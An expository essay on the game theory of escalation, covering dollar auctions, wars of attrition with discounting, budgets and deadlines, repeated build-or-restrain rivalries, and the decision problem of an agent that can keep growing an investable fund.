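A small model of beliefs shows how quickly A should stop treating B's bids as mistakes. Suppose A assigns a 99% probability to B intending to stop at every turn and 1% to B always bidding, and that an agent that intends to stop bids by mistake 1% of the time. After B's first bid, A should consider the two explanations about equally likely. After B's second bid, the chance that B intends to stop is only about 1%. A 5-cent bid for a 100-cent prize is worthwhile only if B is at least 5% likely to stop next, and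 any further bid by B will make stopping look even less likely. A therefore bids twice and gives up, having lost 10 cents. Different numbers would change the length of the contest, but for bidding to go on forever, A's estimate of the chance that B will stop must never fall permanently below 5%, however many times B has bid.

Lescanne accepts something close to this in *Bubbles are rational* (2013), a popular account of the theory. He assumes that the players "have no memory", learn nothing from the past and cannot reflect on their own reasoning, so each turn is for them the start of a new infinite game. He then distinguishes instrumental rationality, which is acting effectively on one's beliefs, from epistemic rationality, which is checking those beliefs against the world. An agent that escalates has only the first, and Lescanne adds that a really rational agent would at some point give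 up its belief in infinite resources. This claim is much more modest than the titles of his papers suggest. Few theorists would deny that an agent can bid forever if it cannot learn that its rival keeps bidding.

His main real-world example is the libel case that McDonald's brought against environmental activists in England. Only two of the five people who had handed out the leaflets at issue, David Morris and Helen Steel, fought the case. Lescanne cites estimates that the case cost the company about £10 million and the activists £30,000, and suggests that the board kept expecting them to give up. That expectation was reasonable at first, since the company's threat had worked on the other three, but it became less reasonable during the trial, which Lescanne says lasted ten years. The contest also had a last step, because it ended with a court's judgment, though neither side chose when that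 would come.

### The 0,1-game

*A simple case of rationality of escalation* responds to the criticism about memory with the 0,1-game, in which whoever stops first gets 0 and the other gets 1. Every profile in which one agent always continues and the other plans infinitely many stops is a subgame perfect equilibrium. The agent that plans the stops gets 0 whenever it stops, so it has no reason to prefer one date to another.

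The paper only conjectures that the game has no other equilibria, but the first part of the argument about the auction proves this. If both agents planned to stop somewhere, one agent's planned stop would at some point be the last before the other's. That agent could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by continuing, because its rival would then be the next to stop. So one agent must never stop, and the other must stop infinitely often for the profile to be terminating.

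An agent in this game can't learn from past moves whether the other will stop. Suppose both agents have continued for 1,000 rounds. Under one equilibrium, A always continues and B plans to stop for the first time in round 1,001. Under another, the roles are reversed. The agents' behavior so far fits both equilibria, as it would after any finite number of rounds. A can believe forever that B will eventually stop, and B can believe the same of A. Both beliefs are false, but no observation ever contradicts them. The example therefore answers Abramsky and Winschel's specific objection that the agents soon know they are outside equilibrium.

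The argument that escalation is rational succeeds only because continuing is free. The 0,1-game is the dollar auction with a prize of 1 (v = 1) and free bids (b = 0). An agent that stops gets 0, while an agent that continues gets 0 or 1 if the game ends, so it can continue whatever it believes about its rival. If each move cost even a thousandth of the prize, an agent that was going to stop first would do better to stop at once. Only the two one-sided equilibria would remain. Because bids would have a cost, a single round in which both agents continued would again show them that they were in neither equilibrium.

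For the same reason, the 0,1-game is a poor model of escalation in the sense of rivals that keep spending to outlast one another. Nobody in it spends anything, and endless play leaves nobody poorer. If endless play were simply worth 0 to both agents, "both always continue" would be an ordinary subgame perfect equilibrium, since stopping also gives 0. There would be no need to combine strategies from different equilibria. In the undiscounted auction this remedy isn't available, because the losses from endless bidding have no limit. (Discounting makes them finite, and a known budget rules out endless bidding altogether.)

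The 0,1-game therefore shows that agents with perfect memory can continue forever without ever having evidence of a mistake, but not that they can do so at a cost, which was the point in dispute.

### People and trained agents in the auction

According to Lescanne and Perrinel, people bid as they do because they treat the auction as endless and find it equally rational to continue or to leave, depending on how seriously they take the opponent's threat.

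The early evidence comes mostly from classrooms. *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016) reports that Keith Murnighan auctioned a $20 bill to a class of about seventy people and the winner paid $54. In the most extreme case Murnighan described, the winner paid $2,000 for $20, but a teacher who publishes a case like that has picked it because it is extreme. The paper also cites a modified auction run by Matteo Migheli, in which bidding did not escalate, though some participants were willing to pay more than the auctioned coin was worth.

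Their own experiment was more controlled, with 48 participants, 16 playing alone and 32 in teams of two. Each player or team faced the same opponent for ten auctions, which gave eight matches of each kind. The prize was 10 units, worth €1, and the smallest bid was 0.1 units. Every new bid restarted a 30-second clock. In equilibrium the winner should pay 0.1 units and the loser nothing, as would also happen under Lescanne and Perrinel's one-sided profiles. Winners and losers both bid far more than that on average, and teams bid less than individuals. The statistical tests treat the 80 auctions of each kind as independent, although they came from only eight matches, so the comparison between teams and individuals is less certain than it appears.

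When asked about their strategy, some participants said they had not understood the game or the opponent at first, and most said they wanted to minimize their losses. These answers suggest inexperience and a reluctance to lose money already spent, more than a belief that the auction could go on forever. *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2019), the published version of the study, adds that individuals learned over time and did nearly as well as teams in the final rounds.

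In a much larger experiment, reported in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation in a live auction*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) recruited 1,395 people in the UK and matched them with each other or with an AI agent, forming 1,033 pairs. Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points, bidding in steps of 5 with no cap. Both sides paid their final bids. Either side could raise at any moment, even while leading, and a round ended when the side that was behind conceded or let 10 seconds pass.

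Both AI agents learned from about 104,000 decisions by 206 pairs of people. One imitated human bidding, while the other gave more weight to choices that had turned out well. Ferraz and Houf also varied what they told participants about the opponent, but everything they said was true.

The typical pair did not escalate very far. The median pair's closing price averaged 50 points over the 30 rounds, half the value of the prize. But 14.2% of pairs averaged more than 100 points, and 3.8% averaged 200 or more. Prices fell over the rounds in every group.

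In the most wasteful equilibrium with random bidding, two bidders together pay the whole prize on average. With the same prize and steps, the average closing price would be 52.5 points, close to the observed median. This fits Ødegaard and Zheng's suggestion that the escalation seen in experiments is a failure to coordinate on one of many equilibria and needs no psychological explanation. But the equilibrium doesn't explain the pairs with the highest averages, since fewer than one pair in a thousand would average more than 100 points over 30 rounds by chance. The comparison is rough because the real auction allowed leaders to raise their own bids and the same pairs met repeatedly.

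The payment scheme may explain part of the extreme bidding. Participants with a negative final balance received no bonus but owed nothing, so for someone already far below zero, another bid was in effect free, as in the 0,1-game.

Some of the findings fit Lescanne and Perrinel's explanation, in which bidding depends on what a person thinks of the opponent. Telling participants that the opponent was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points, whoever they actually faced. Telling them that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. Ferraz and Houf assigned these descriptions by session, so other differences between sessions could have contributed.

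The details fit Lescanne and Perrinel's account less well. Their account concerns the agent that is behind and must decide whether the rival will give up, but the descriptions had no detectable effect on how often participants responded when behind. The descriptions did change how often participants raised their own bid while already ahead, a move that does not exist in the alternating auction. Such raises made up 54% of what the typical participant added to the price after the opening bid. Participants may have meant them to intimidate the opponent, but neither of the two one-sided equilibria requires them.

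Another difficulty is that the players in *Bubbles are rational* learn nothing from the past, whereas prices fell with experience in both Ferraz and Houf's experiment and that of Morone and colleagues. Because this learning took place from one auction to the next, people could still bid forgetfully within a single auction, but it makes forgetful bidding a less plausible description of how they behave.

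The explanation is also hard to test, because it allows an agent to continue or stop at any turn and so fits a contest of any length. A useful test would vary whether participants can see an end to the auction and ask them during play what they expect the opponent to do. Ferraz and Houf asked only about the opponent's identity, after the last round. 78% of participants guessed that they had faced an AI, including 61.4% of those who had been told for certain that the opponent was human.

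Facing either AI agent instead of a human lowered the median price by 9.3 points. It also reduced the share of pairs in which both sides finished with a positive balance, from 14.9% of human pairs to 5.1% of pairs with an agent. Some human pairs settled into an unspoken truce and took turns winning at low prices. The agents had little chance to learn this, since both sides finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 pairs in their training data.

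The agents also never conceded when they were only one step behind, so a person could win a round only by raising again while in the lead. The agent trained to favor successful choices earned more on average than the imitating one, but its median result over 30 rounds was a loss of 85 points. Both agents kept bidding because of the human play they had learned from and Ferraz and Houf's rule for when the agents would concede, not because they reasoned about an infinite game or chose between equilibria.

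## How discounting and the horizon change a contest between rivals

The auctions in the previous section had no discount factor, so endless bidding had no finite payoff. Discounting gives endless play a finite value that an agent can compare with the value of stopping. But discounting removes fewer equilibria than one might expect, and patience alone often has little effect on how long rivals fight.

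### The contest with a discount factor

Two agents, A and B, take turns. The mover either continues, at a cost of c = 1, or stops. An agent that stops gets 0 from then on, and its rival gets a prize worth v = 10 at that step. The discount factor is δ = 0.9. Past spending does not affect the choice, so all payoffs below count from the present move onward.

If both agents always continue, the mover pays 1 now, 1 two steps later, and so on forever. Its payoff is

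−c/(1 − δ²) = −1/0.19 ≈ −5.26.

Stopping gives 0, so the mover would gain by stopping, and "both always continue" is not an equilibrium.

With discounting, the two one-sided profiles remain equilibria whenever δv ≥ c. If B always stops, A spends 1 to continue and gets the prize one step later, when its present value is 9, so A gains 8. If A never stops, B would only waste 1 by continuing. When δv > c, the argument from the undiscounted auction still shows that these are the only equilibria without randomization. When δ is below 0.1, even a certain win at the next step is worth less than the 1 spent to continue, so both agents stop at every move.

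Escalation can also still arise in the way Lescanne describes. If A follows one of the one-sided equilibria while B follows the other, both can continue forever. With discounting, the loss from this mistake is finite, at 5.26 for the agent that moves first and 4.74 for its rival.

The agents can also randomize. Suppose the rival will stop at its next move with probability q. If it doesn't, the agent faces the same decision again, which is worth 0 when stopping is one of its best choices. Continuing is therefore worth −c + qδv, and the agent is indifferent when

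q = c/(δv) = 1/9.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each mover continues with probability 1 − c/(δv) = 8/9. The expected number of continuing moves before somebody stops is δv/c − 1 = 8.

| δ | Value of endless continuing, to the mover | Chance of continuing at each move | Expected continuing moves | Chance that the two together spend more than the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.33 | 80% | 4 | 9% |
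| 0.9 | −5.26 | 88.9% | 8 | 27% |
| 0.99 | −50.25 | 89.9% | 8.9 | 31% |

Raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the loss from endless play almost ten times as large but adds less than one move to the average contest. Without discounting, the average would be 9 moves. The distant future has so little effect because a randomizing agent weighs only the loss from one move against the chance of a prize one step later.

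Even this small effect comes from the order of moves. In *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition* (Morgan, 2005), two firms decide simultaneously in each period whether to concede. A firm that stays in either wins the prize or pays 1 in that same period, so the discount factor cancels out when the firm compares staying in with conceding. Each firm concedes with probability 1/(1 + v), or 1/11 for a prize of 10, whatever δ is.

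In both versions, the chance that the contest ends at the next move doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. Morgan mentions studies by Nathan Myhrvold and colleagues that found the same pattern in when technology patent lawsuits settle. This is weak support for the model, since settlements would also follow the pattern if unrelated events, such as a change of management, triggered them at a steady rate.

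### An uncertain end

If the contest can also end by chance, with nobody getting the prize, the effective discount factor is sδ, as before, where s is the contest's chance of surviving each step. With s = 0.95 and δ = 0.9, this is 0.855, and each mover continues with a probability of about 0.883.

Agents that discounted only out of impatience, with a δ of 0.855 and no risk of the contest ending by chance, would continue with the same probability. But their contests would last 7.6 continuing moves on average, compared with 5.5 when chance can end the contest. The two kinds of discounting lead to the same strategies but different amounts of spending, so an observer can't infer from an agent's strategy alone how long its contests will last.

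### A prize that keeps paying

So far the prize has been worth 10 however patient the agents are. Many prizes instead bring in a steady income, as a monopoly does. If the winner gets 1 per step forever, the prize is worth 1/(1 − δ) when it arrives. That is again 10 at δ = 0.9, but 2 at δ = 0.5 and 100 at δ = 0.99. The expected number of continuing moves in the symmetric equilibrium is then:

| δ | Prize fixed at 10 | Prize of 1 per step forever |
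|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 98 |

Patience now makes a large difference because it raises the value of winning without changing the cost of the next move. To predict how long patient rivals will fight, we therefore need to know whether they are competing for a single payment or a lasting position.

### When both continue forever

Mutual continuing is generally not an equilibrium, but the 0,1-game, in which the prize is 1 and moves are free, is an exception. With discounting, endless play is naturally worth 0, the same as stopping, so it is a subgame perfect equilibrium for both players to always continue, at every δ.

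Any positive cost eliminates this equilibrium. With c = 0.001 and δ = 0.9, continuing forever is worth about −0.005, so stopping is better. In the random equilibrium, the agents still continue for 899 moves on average and together spend about 0.9, almost the whole value of the prize. Expected total spending is always δv − c, so lowering c makes the contest longer and slightly increases the amount wasted.

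Mutual continuing can also be an equilibrium when both agents lose by it, if stopping would lose them more. In the contest with v = 10 and c = 1, suppose that an agent that stops suffers a loss L. If the two software agents from the first section were bidding for computing capacity, for example, the one that gave up might also lose its existing customers. An agent that continues forever loses at most 5.26, whatever its rival does. If L is greater than 5.26, neither agent should ever stop, so endless spending by both is the only equilibrium.

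This is escalation in the full sense, and neither agent has a mistaken belief about the other. It doesn't need infinite wealth either, because an income of 1 every two steps is enough to pay for it. More patient agents give more weight to the endless costs, so a one-off loss has to be larger to keep them escalating. The threshold is 1.33 at δ = 0.5 and 50.25 at δ = 0.99.

If the loss recurs at every step, patience hardly matters. An agent that stops and then loses ℓ per step forever has a total loss of ℓ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the cost of endless continuing when

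ℓ > c/(1 + δ).

The threshold is 0.67 at δ = 0.5, 0.53 at δ = 0.9 and 0.50 at δ = 0.99. Very patient agents will keep fighting forever if they lose slightly more per step by giving up than by fighting.

### Doubts about the random equilibrium

Of the three equilibria in the basic contest, only the random one produces long fights, and there are several reasons to doubt it as a prediction.

The mixed equilibrium has odd implications when the rivals value the prize differently. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to A and 5 to B. To keep A indifferent between stopping and continuing, B must stop with probability 1/(0.9 × 10) = 1/9 at each move. To keep B indifferent, A must stop with probability 1/(0.9 × 5) = 2/9. The agent that values the prize more is therefore twice as likely to stop at each of its moves, and B wins 72% of contests in which A moves first.

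Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, find the same pattern without discounting. They then consider two changes to the contest, and in both the player with the higher value wins immediately:

- Each player has a small chance of being an obstinate type that never drops out. This leaves a single equilibrium, and as the chance shrinks to zero, its outcome approaches an immediate win for the player with the higher value.
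- Players can raise their bids by as much as they like, instead of one step at a time. A player with the higher value could then make a bid too large for its rival to match profitably. It never has to do so, because the rival foresees this and gives up.

The second result requires the values to differ by at least one bidding step. Dekel and colleagues credit Wolfgang Leininger with publishing versions of most of their results in 1991.

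Random changes in players' payoffs during a fight can also eliminate equilibria in which the players randomize. In *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon study contests with such changes in which the players also get different payoffs from leaving. The researchers find no equilibrium in which players randomize and respond only to current conditions, however small the random changes and the difference in leaving payoffs are. If either is absent, such equilibria exist.

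These results make long fights between well-informed rivals look less likely. They don't apply when an agent loses so much by stopping that neither should ever stop, because neither agent randomizes in that equilibrium.

### Known budgets

The contest can end almost immediately if each agent has a limited budget and both know the limits. Suppose A has enough for 51 continuing moves and B for 50, and A moves first. If both kept going, B would run out first. A would therefore continue at its last move, so B would do better to stop just before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so A continues once, B stops, and A wins after spending 1 unit.

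Dekel and colleagues prove in general that, in auctions with fixed steps, the player with the larger budget wins at once, even if its rival values the prize more. If the budgets are equal, the second mover wins. They also show that nobody randomizes in equilibrium if at least one budget is finite, however large. The players never come close to spending their budgets, yet the budgets determine the winner. This gives rivals a reason to accumulate reserves before a contest, even if they expect to spend almost nothing in it.

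O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked backward from the budget to solve the version in which players can raise their bids by any amount. The prize is $1, bids are in units of 5 cents, and each player has $2.50. O'Neill assumes that a player indifferent between bidding and not bidding doesn't bid.

1. A bid of $2.50 wins because the rival can't top it.
2. A player that has already bid $1.55 can reach $2.50 for another 95 cents, which is worth paying for a dollar. A player that has bid less would have to add at least $1, so it won't.
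3. A bid of $1.55 is therefore safe against a rival that has bid less. If the rival bids somewhere between $1.60 and $2.45, the first player will go to $2.50 and win.
4. By the same reasoning, the next safe bid is 95 cents lower, at 60 cents.
5. Another 95 cents lower would be below zero. The first player therefore opens at 60 cents, and the other stays silent.

Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, give the general formula for equal budgets. With the budget b and the prize s both measured in bidding units, the opening bid is

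(b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Here b = 50 and s = 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, so the opening bid is 12 units, or 60 cents, as in O'Neill's example.

The opening bid depends closely on the budget. It is 95 cents if each player has $2.85, but 5 cents if each has $2.90. As the budgets grow, the opening bid keeps cycling through the same values and doesn't approach a limit, so O'Neill's solution can't be extended to an auction with unlimited budgets.

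*A simple case of rationality of escalation* objects that theorists who limit the players' money avoid escalation only by forbidding it. This is a fair objection to using O'Neill's result as a solution to the endless auction. But most real rivals have limited money, and O'Neill found that such players should stop long before they reach their limits. His players never bid against each other, although the limits alone would have prevented only endless bidding.

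### What the budget result requires

O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction exploits some irrationality in the bidders and is not a trap in itself. Later work found several ways for rational players to escalate.

In *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, Leininger (1989) confirmed that players shouldn't bid against each other when bidding units are fixed. But in a more general model, he found equilibria in which bids escalate. The players are firm at first, then become conciliatory and settle on a common level of commitment, which Leininger calls a draw. Waniek and colleagues attribute this escalation to random strategies.

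O'Neill's solution also requires the players to know each other's strength. Demange (1992), in *Rational Escalation*, proved that if they are uncertain about it, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. On this account, escalation is mainly a struggle to find out which player is stronger, and the players' spending reveals this.

Another requirement is that the players care only about their own payoffs. Waniek and colleagues consider a malicious player, which wants only to maximize its rival's loss, against a player that follows O'Neill's strategy and does not suspect malice. Each has $2.50 to bid. The ordinary player opens at 60 cents, and the malicious one bids 65 cents. The ordinary player then bids $1.55, expecting to win, but the malicious one bids $2.50, so together they pay $4.05 for a one-dollar prize.

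Rivals can escalate even without this surprise. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (2017), Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues assume that both players know how spiteful the other is. If each gives at least as much weight to the other's loss as to its own profit, they bid until one has spent its whole budget and the other has spent all but the value of the prize. With the same numbers, they pay $2.50 and $1.50. The budget limits this escalation, but knowing about it doesn't prevent the escalation. When both players are only mildly spiteful, the auction usually ends after a single bid.

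### A distant deadline

A known last step has much the same effect as a known budget. Suppose the prize disappears if nobody has stopped after move 1,000. The agent with that move would spend 1 and gain nothing by continuing, so by backward induction it should always stop and its rival should always continue. If continuing at move 1,000 won the prize instead, the roles would be reversed. In both cases the contest ends after at most one continuing move.

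The deadline affects play even with discounting, because backward induction relies on a comparison at each position. An agent compares the 0 it would get by stopping with the gain of 8 it would get by continuing against a rival that is about to stop. The difference is as large at move 1 as at move 999. At δ = 0.9, a payoff 1,000 steps away is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of its face value, but the agent's choice at the start doesn't depend on that payoff.

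The result therefore depends on both agents following a long chain of reasoning without error and trusting each other to do the same. If both ignored the deadline and randomized as in the endless contest, neither could gain noticeably at the outset by accounting for the deadline. The long contest is consistent with approximate rationality, whereas backward induction predicts a very different outcome.

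Deadlines also matter when each player's valuation of the prize is private. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that without a deadline there is a continuum of equilibria. In one of its examples, valuations follow an exponential distribution and fighting costs 1 per unit of time. For any positive γ, there is an equilibrium in which a player that values the prize at θ quits at time γθ²/2 and a rival with the same valuation quits at θ²/(2γ). At γ = 3, the first player holds out nine times as long as a rival with the same valuation, only because both players expect it to.

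Myatt (2005) found that a time limit of any length leaves only one equilibrium when the players' valuations come from different distributions. When the limit is very long, the player that appears weaker almost always quits at once, even though its actual valuation may be higher. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero report that Myatt's 2025 work reaches the same conclusion for increasingly distant deadlines.

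The effect of a deadline depends on what the players know about each other. When one player appears stronger, the contest ends quickly, though the weaker player may win. Demange's result about escalation concerns players who can resolve their uncertainty only by fighting.

### Building or restraint

In the contests so far, one player's exit ends the rivalry. Arms races and similar rivalries often have no such exit, and the players choose again at every step. Suppose two rivals decide simultaneously at each step whether to build or to restrain themselves, with these payoffs (A's first):

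| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with building in the place of defection.

When the last step is known, backward induction leads both players to build at every step, as in the first section's prisoner's dilemma. This result requires the payoffs to stay the same throughout. In *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) identify an exception in which cooperation gradually makes defection less attractive to the players. They may then come to prefer cooperation in the late periods, and the threat to withdraw it can support cooperation from the start.

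With no last step, restraint can last. Suppose each player restrains itself until somebody builds, then builds forever. Continued restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Building now gives 4, followed by 1 at every later step. Restraint is an equilibrium when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and building is worth 13. If the rivalry can end by chance and continues to the next round with probability s, restraint is worth at least as much as building when sδ ≥ 1/3.

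Mutual building is also an equilibrium at every δ, because a player that restrains itself against a rival that always builds gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later. Patience therefore makes restraint possible but not certain.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that either ended at random or had a fixed length. The prospect of future play significantly reduced opportunistic behavior, and its effect closely followed the theoretical predictions.

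The threshold of 1/3 applies when a player can respond one step after its rival builds. If a response takes k steps, the builder gets 4 at each of those steps, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. With a delay of ten steps, δ must be at least 0.896. An agent with δ = 0.9 would just be deterred at ten steps, but not at eleven. Faster detection can therefore deter building as effectively as greater patience.

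### Many possible agreements

Full restraint and constant building are only two of the possible outcomes. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than 1, the payoff it can guarantee itself by building.

For example, the players could agree that A builds at every second step while B always restrains itself, and that both will build at every step from then on if either breaks the agreement. A's payoffs alternate between 4 and 3, averaging about 3.5. B's alternate between 0 and 3, averaging about 1.5, which is still better for B than constant building. The agreement is an equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.77. B would prefer the reverse agreement, in which B builds at every second step and A always restrains itself.

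The players then have a reason to fight over which agreement to adopt. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states usually have to bargain over the terms of a treaty first and then enforce it. A longer "shadow of the future", meaning more weight on later payoffs, makes enforcement easier. But it also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with them for longer.

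The favored player in the lopsided agreement gets about 2 more per step than its rival. The discounted sum of that advantage is about 20 at δ = 0.9 and 200 at δ = 0.99, while a player loses about as much as before for each step it holds out. The bargaining is therefore a contest for a prize that yields a benefit at every step, the kind of contest that patience made much longer. Fearon suggests that this explains the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the standard theory of cooperation, which considers only enforcement.

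### When building removes the rival

Restraint depends on the threat of future punishment. If building alone removes the rival for good, nobody is left to carry out the threat. Suppose the builder gets 4 at the step when it removes the rival and r at every later step. Building is then worth 4 + δr/(1 − δ), while restraint is worth

3/(1 − δ) = 3 + 3δ/(1 − δ).

If r is at least 3, building is better by at least 1 at every δ below 1, so restraint can't be sustained however patient the rivals are.

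When r is more than 3, patience makes matters worse by increasing the gain from building. With r = 4, the gain is 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 at δ = 0.5, 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found a similar effect in a model of conflict over time. Inefficiency rose with the weight agents gave to the future, the potential growth of their resources, their initial endowments and the effectiveness of conflict.

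When r is less than 3, restraint is still possible if δ ≥ 1/(4 − r). The threshold is 1/2 for r = 2 and 2/3 for r = 2.5. The same formula covers removal attempts that can fail, with r as the average payoff per step after the attempt. Suppose removal succeeds 90% of the time and then pays 3 per step, while failure leads to constant building. Then r is 2.8, and restraint requires a δ of at least 0.83. If success pays 4 per step instead, restraint fails at every δ below 1 once the chance of success reaches two in three.

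Mutual building remains an equilibrium in all these cases, because a player that held back while its rival kept building would be removed. Each player now builds to avoid being outlasted, so endless building counts as escalation. In the original game, neither player could outlast the other, and constant building was only a failure to cooperate.

### Outcomes by horizon

The table uses the original payoffs for both games, with no extra loss from stopping and no removal of a rival. The contest entries assume δv > c, or sδv > c if the contest can end by chance.

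| Horizon | Contest for a prize | Building or restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Known last step | At most one continuing move; the rule at the last step decides the winner | Both always build |
| Uncertain end, with no known maximum | One-sided equilibria or random contests, with sδ in place of δ; chance cuts some contests short | Restraint possible if sδ ≥ 1/3; mutual building always possible |
| Endless, with discounting | One-sided equilibria, or random contests averaging δv/c − 1 continuing moves; mutual continuing only if it is free | Restraint possible if δ ≥ 1/3; mutual building always possible |
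| Endless, without discounting | One-sided equilibria, or random contests averaging v/c − 1 continuing moves; endless continuing has no finite payoff | Restraint and mutual building both possible if players compare average payoffs |

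## When a discounting agent keeps accumulating on its own

An agent with no rival can still have reason to build up resources. Suppose a software agent has a fund that it can spend on its goal or leave invested, and the invested part grows by a factor G at each step. The best time to spend depends on γG, the discount factor times the growth factor, and on how much the agent gains from spending more.

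### Growing or using a stock

In the simplest case, value is linear, so spending twice as much is worth twice as much. If the agent starts with 1 unit and spends the whole fund at step t, the discounted value is

γᵗGᵗ = (γG)ᵗ.

When γG is below 1, the discounted value of spending falls with every step of delay, so the agent spends everything immediately. When γG is exactly 1, the agent does equally well whenever it spends. When γG is above 1, waiting another step is always better.

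If G = 1.1 and γ = 0.95, then γG = 1.045. After 50 steps, a fund that starts at 1 unit has grown to about 117 units. Discounting reduces the value of each unit to about 0.077, so spending the fund then is worth about 9, compared with 1 at the start. Spending it after 100 steps is worth about 82. No optimal plan exists, because waiting another step before spending always increases the value, but an agent that waits forever never spends anything and gets 0.

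Plans to spend at step 10, step 100 and so on increase in value without limit as spending is delayed, but the plan they approach, never spending, has no value. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes such cases as discontinuities at infinity. A tail condition would rule them out, but no such condition holds here because the fund grows faster than discounting shrinks its value.

Spending the fund in parts doesn't solve the problem. An agent that spends 4% of its fund at every step gets an infinite discounted total, and so does one that spends 3%. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) describes a way to compare such plans by their running totals. A plan is at least as good as another if, from some time on, its running total is always at least as high. By this standard, the agent can improve any plan that includes some spending by delaying one unit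 of it by a step. It can then spend 1.1 units, which are worth 1.045 after discounting, and leave the rest of the plan the same.

Deciding afresh at each step does not help either. An agent that expects to spend later does better to wait. But if it reasons this way at every step, it never spends, and its expectation is false, as in the procrastination paradox. If it expects never to spend, it should spend now. So no plan makes the best choice at every step, given the choices that follow.

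### Ever Better Wine

The philosopher John Pollock posed an undiscounted version of this problem in 1983. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), he imagines a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves forever, and asks when we should drink it. Waiting another year is always better, but someone who always waits never drinks the wine.

With discounting, many such wines have a best date to open them. If the wine's quality starts at zero and rises by one point a year, years 19 and 20 are equally good and better than any other for a drinker with γ = 0.95. If the quality after t years is t/(t + 1), which approaches 1, the best year is year 4. A wine that improves by 10% a year forever still has no best date, because it is the same problem as the fund.

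Without discounting, a limit on quality doesn't help. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* gives an example in which you name any positive number r and receive 1 − r units of utility. You always get less than 1, but naming half your number would have given you more. The difficulty is that there is always a better option, which can happen even when utility is limited.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) accepts that "What should I do?" has no single answer when there is no best option. The options can still be ranked, so year 20 is a better choice than year 10. The drinker can get close to the maximum quality, if there is a limit, by choosing a very late date. Without a limit, every date is far worse than some later date, and the same is true of the fund when γG is above 1.

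Arntzenius and his coauthors also consider agents that make one choice at a time. In one puzzle, a man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven for every day he first spends in Hell. He accepts the offer every evening, so after 100 days he is owed 200 days in Heaven, but he never stops to collect them. They say his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which offers he will accept later.

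Their main example, Satan's Apple, removes this mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve can take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does with the others. If she makes all the choices at once, she can take a large finite number. If she chooses one piece at a time and knows that no choice affects the later ones, standard decision theory tells her to take every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is not irrational. She is expelled because she cannot bind herself to a plan such as taking the first million pieces and then stopping.

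Eve's binding has to be extremely reliable. If she has even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she is practically certain to take infinitely many. The binding can be less reliable in the case of the fund. An agent that binds itself to spend the fund at step 50 has to keep its commitment only once, because spending the fund ends the problem.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defense of standard decision theory. He argues that we should not excuse a decision rule just because it leads to disaster only for agents that can't bind themselves, and that excusing it would have surprising implications for other debates. This dispute is about whether to blame the rule, and it doesn't change the prediction that an agent following the rule without binding itself will take every piece.

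An agent could instead settle for a result that is good enough. Suppose 5 units of discounted value are enough, and the fund can provide them from step 37. The agent may then spend the fund, but it may also wait, since a better result remains available. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that settling for enough therefore permits postponement at every step, and suggests judging whole strategies instead of single acts. Under that approach, "spend at step 37" is good enough and "never spend" is not. But this makes the rightness of an act depend on a rule and not directly on the act's own consequences, which not everyone will accept.

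Pollock later argued in *Against Optimality* that rational choice cannot require an optimal plan. An agent in a complex world can nearly always improve a plan by adding steps that serve another goal, so there is usually no best plan. He proposes that the agent combine the plans it has adopted into a master plan and compare possible master plans by expected value. This lets an agent act without an optimal plan, but it doesn't solve the wine problem, because postponing the date by another year always improves the plan.

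### When extra spending is worth less

An optimal plan can exist even with γG above 1 if the value of extra spending falls as the agent spends more. Suppose that spending c at a step is worth ln c, so that each doubling adds the same amount of value. If the agent moves a small amount ε from step t to the next step, it loses ε/cₜ and gains γGε/cₜ₊₁. In an optimal plan, these must be equal, so

cₜ₊₁ = γG · cₜ.

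The agent achieves this by spending a share 1 − γ of the fund at every step and leaving the rest invested, so the fund is multiplied by γG each step. At γ = 0.95, the agent spends 5% per step and the fund grows by 4.5%. At γ = 0.90, it spends 10% and the fund shrinks by 1%. The fund still grows only if γG is above 1, but now the agent spends some of it at every step.

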